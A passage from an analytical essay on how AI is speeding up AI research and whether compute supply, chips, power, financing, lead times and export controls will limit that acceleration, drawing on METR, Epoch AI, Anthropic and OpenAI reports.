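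Anthropic's safety policy also depends on what is causing faster progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report stated this less confidently, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

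METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that their risk of causing catastrophe was low. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company already has. This is less clear if much of the speedup came from experiment compute, and would then depend on whether the policy counts chips that the company added because of AI.

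### What the speedup implies about bottlenecks

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR as finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this forecast but interprets it as a sign that Anthropic can obtain more chips for experiments. On that reading, the forecast does not show that research can keep speeding up on the chips Anthropic already has.

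Tom Davidson, whose 2025 essay argued that compute would probably not stop an intelligence explosion early on, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon. He finds it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

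- *More capable AI does more research labor.* Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labor.
- *More labor produces more research, even without more compute.* He thinks this effect is stronger than he had assumed, but that compute could still become a bottleneck.
- *More research makes AI more capable.* He raised his estimate here only a little. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which suggests that improvements were easier to find than he had expected.

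Compute matters most in the second stage. Davidson argues that speeding up labor alone has already roughly doubled progress, which rules out the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists, in which faster labor barely helps because researchers are waiting for experiments. Compute could still run short later, when labor has grown further, and he had always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck. It is also unclear how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer discover algorithms that work only at larger scale.

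Davidson's argument against the strong view assumes that growth in compute did not speed up. He published his post about two weeks before Tadepalli's, and METR's finding supports the assumption only for training compute. If experiment compute grew along with labor, progress would have sped up even if output depended entirely on whichever of the two was scarcer. The strongest bottleneck view holds only if experiment compute rose to about 2.5 times what its earlier trend predicted, in line with the speedup in algorithms. That is a large increase for one year. A smaller increase would still leave evidence in Davidson's favor, but weaker evidence than he thinks.

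Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. AI companies may provide better data. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures, including how a lab divides its compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures. A series of such snapshots would show whether experiments received more chips as AI took over more of the labor.

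### What agents finish and what holds researchers up

OpenAI has published two accounts of how agents affect its own research. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But the company expected overall progress to increase more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

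A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

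These rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are still far from full automation. If a researcher gives every two-to-four-hour task to an agent and then does the failed 54% without any help, the work takes 54% as long as before, a 1.85-fold speedup, ignoring the time spent checking. The true gain could be much larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone and take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. Still, the success rates alone give no reason to expect a tenfold gain.

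Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Improving that code lets a company serve the same customers with fewer chips, so agents were weak at one of the jobs that could most directly relieve a compute shortage.

The agents also use a lot of compute. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 380 H100 chips around the clock for experiments.

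Statements from staff suggest that writing code is no longer the main constraint. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said that researchers can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

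These are remarks by a few employees, and Anthropic's researchers do not all agree on what made them faster. But the remarks are consistent with economics. When AI makes code easier to produce, the inputs it has not made easier to obtain become scarcer in comparison. For these researchers, those inputs are chips and good ideas.

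## How fast the supply of compute can grow

If chips are one of the limits on AI research, the pace of AI progress depends partly on how quickly companies can make, house, power and pay for more of them. The supply has grown very fast since 2022, but several of the trends behind that growth cannot continue for long.

### Recent growth

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6). The recent growth rate is much less certain because most figures for the largest recent training runs are informal estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

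Chip sales are easier to track. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. In January 2026, Luke Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That trend included 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. In October, Epoch AI found that since 2024 the capacity added each quarter had grown only 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Over five years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies capacity by about 390, and growth of 2.5-fold by about 98. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

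The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had access to 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later, and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by then. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the chips in operation, so they could still grow by taking a larger share.

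Companies cannot increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for long. If two companies with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

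The supply of compute would keep growing even if spending did not. If annual spending had stayed at its 2025 level while chips gave 30% more computation per dollar each year, the world's stock of compute, which tripled in 2025, would still have grown about 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

Demand has grown even faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

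### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can hold up production. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, relays his forecast that memory and processor production, not US electricity, will limit AI by 2030. This is one analyst's opinion, though memory is already the main constraint on China's largest AI chipmaker.

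Output can still jump when new capacity comes into use. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The total computing power of these shipments doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful.

Peak speed also doesn't fully measure supply, because faster memory and faster links between chips let each chip do more useful work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Inference compute may therefore become plentiful sooner than training compute.

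### Electricity and sites

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

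Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites suggests a pause in the growth of the largest site. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no other site on the list was due to pass it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, but the trend of doubling every seven months would give about 5 million by then, which puts the plans three or four months behind. Companies may add new sites, but existing projects may also run late.

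A large data center needs either a grid connection or its own power plant, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Patel thinks that gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades can supply another 20 gigawatts a year. Data centers also need permits, which local residents can delay or block if they object to the noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Building in several places reduces the risk from any single grid connection or permit. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers for one of its expansions, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts.

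### Financing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information, introducing a panel of executives whose companies rent out AI chips, argued that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. It cited a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require about $7 trillion in investment.

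Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is not a bottleneck in the near term. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

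The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Google similarly guarantees part of the rent on the five data centers.

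The case shows that investors will lend tens of billions of dollars against revenue that does not yet exist, but not that they would lend trillions. The guarantees depend on the finances of a few large suppliers, and Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar projects by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone for those projects would cost about $700 billion. The five largest American cloud companies were also on course, from the third quarter of 2026, to invest more than the cash their operations generated, so further growth will rely increasingly on borrowing or savings.

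### Why larger expansions take longer

More spending cannot raise the supply of chips beyond what existing factories can make until new ones are built. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. This is because at each scale the lab runs into a constraint that takes longer to remove.

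| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

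Longer lead times slow growth because investors do not want to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. Three tenfold expansions take six years if each takes two years, but nine if they take two, three and four. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

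The essay also gives reasons why the delay could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could pay for speed. Epoch AI concedes that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

Events since then have mostly gone against the forecast. Investors financed Anthropic's next expansion without waiting for its revenue, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Even the largest data centers have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, though they often open with only part of their planned capacity. But the argument applies most strongly to spending at the bottom of the table, where labs would need new chip factories. No lab's spending had reached that level by late 2026.

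### The forecast of 2022

Experts have predicted the end of rapid compute growth before. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the growth of the previous decade could not last and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, an average increase of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET argued that this growth had to slow because training was expensive, chips were in limited supply, and training very large models congested the data traffic between processors. It expected researchers to move from "brute-force" methods to approaches for specific applications, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of just trying to outspend rivals on compute.

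Growth in training compute did slow a little. Grok 4, from 2025, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 did five years earlier, which means training compute was growing about 4.4-fold a year. But researchers kept scaling up, and companies spent far more than CSET thought practical, mostly on general models. CSET was right that better algorithms would matter more, since these and better data have contributed much of the progress since 2022.

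That forecast failed, so new ones deserve caution, but the limits are now closer. In 2022, a lab could increase its spending a hundredfold without much effect on the world economy. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is now approaching 1% of world economic output, so a hundredfold increase would take nearly all of today's output.

### Slower growth and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay better AI. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has three parts:

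1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth rate of experiment compute.
3. Training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

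These assumptions imply that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. By the paper's estimates, 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454%, and 1% more experiment compute eventually makes algorithms 0.95% more efficient. Increasing both training and experiment compute by 1% therefore eventually lengthens the horizon by 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89%. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. If compute doubles every year, the horizon doubles every 13 or 14 months.

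Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

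To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some sign of levelling off among the largest models. Including this levelling off in the forecast increases the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

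The second assumption is the most doubtful, because it leaves out research labor. The paper tests a version with human staff, in which halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes that labor grows only 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did. If AI made research labor grow tenfold a year and compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 28%. The original model also rules out self-sustaining acceleration, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

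Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend behind the forecast, increasing eight- to tenfold a year since 2024. A time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is three and a half doublings beyond what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in February 2026. At the faster pace, models would reach it in the spring of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown could delay it. The forecast may still be useful for later milestones. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), made the milder prediction that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

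### A cap on research compute

A government could also slow AI research without reducing the number of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use their compute and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. This share includes compute for experiments, training, producing training data and running the AI agents that help with all three. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

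Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute used to improve models, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve its models, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. The cap would cut this compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute kept growing fourfold a year, 15% of the new total would match the old amount after about 13 months, which is close to their estimate.

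The length of the delay depends on how fast the supply of compute is growing. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the company would need about 19 months to make up the difference. The delay would be shorter if AI researchers could partly compensate for the missing experiments, or if the company could disguise research as something else. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use that time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

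### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so Chinese developers are a partial natural experiment in building AI with less compute. Epoch AI's import data suggest that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

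Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei's chip production depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But it also estimates that Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, so the gap in total computing power would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

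Chinese developers rely on foreign chips for much of their compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Software is another obstacle to replacing foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

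Despite all this, Chinese models are only months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. It was the strongest in that field among models whose developers release the weights, or trained parameters.

A lag this short is about what we would expect if compute mattered a great deal. American training compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve at the same time. If American and Chinese labs use equally good algorithms, and the largest training runs in each country are proportional to its total compute, then even a ninefold disadvantage in compute amounts to less than a year of progress.

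| American advantage in compute | Lag if algorithms improve threefold a year | Lag if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 8.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 9-fold | 9.7 months | 6.7 months |

The match with the observed lag is suggestive, but several things confound the comparison. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they don't have to make every discovery themselves. Without these benefits, the lag would probably be longer. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow Chinese developers too. A lab's models also depend more on its share of the country's chips than on the national total. Finally, the gap in cybersecurity may differ from the gap in other abilities.

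Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies knows exactly which chips they use. Huawei announced support for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April 2026, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. But Ryan Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei's statement did not specify whether the chips were used for the costly pretraining or only for a later, cheaper stage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like customer identification rules to find out how Chinese companies use compute.

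Parrack expects the difference in compute between American and Chinese developers to matter more as AI improves, because chips can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. If he is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind as AI takes over more of the research, unless they gain better access to chips or keep learning from American models.
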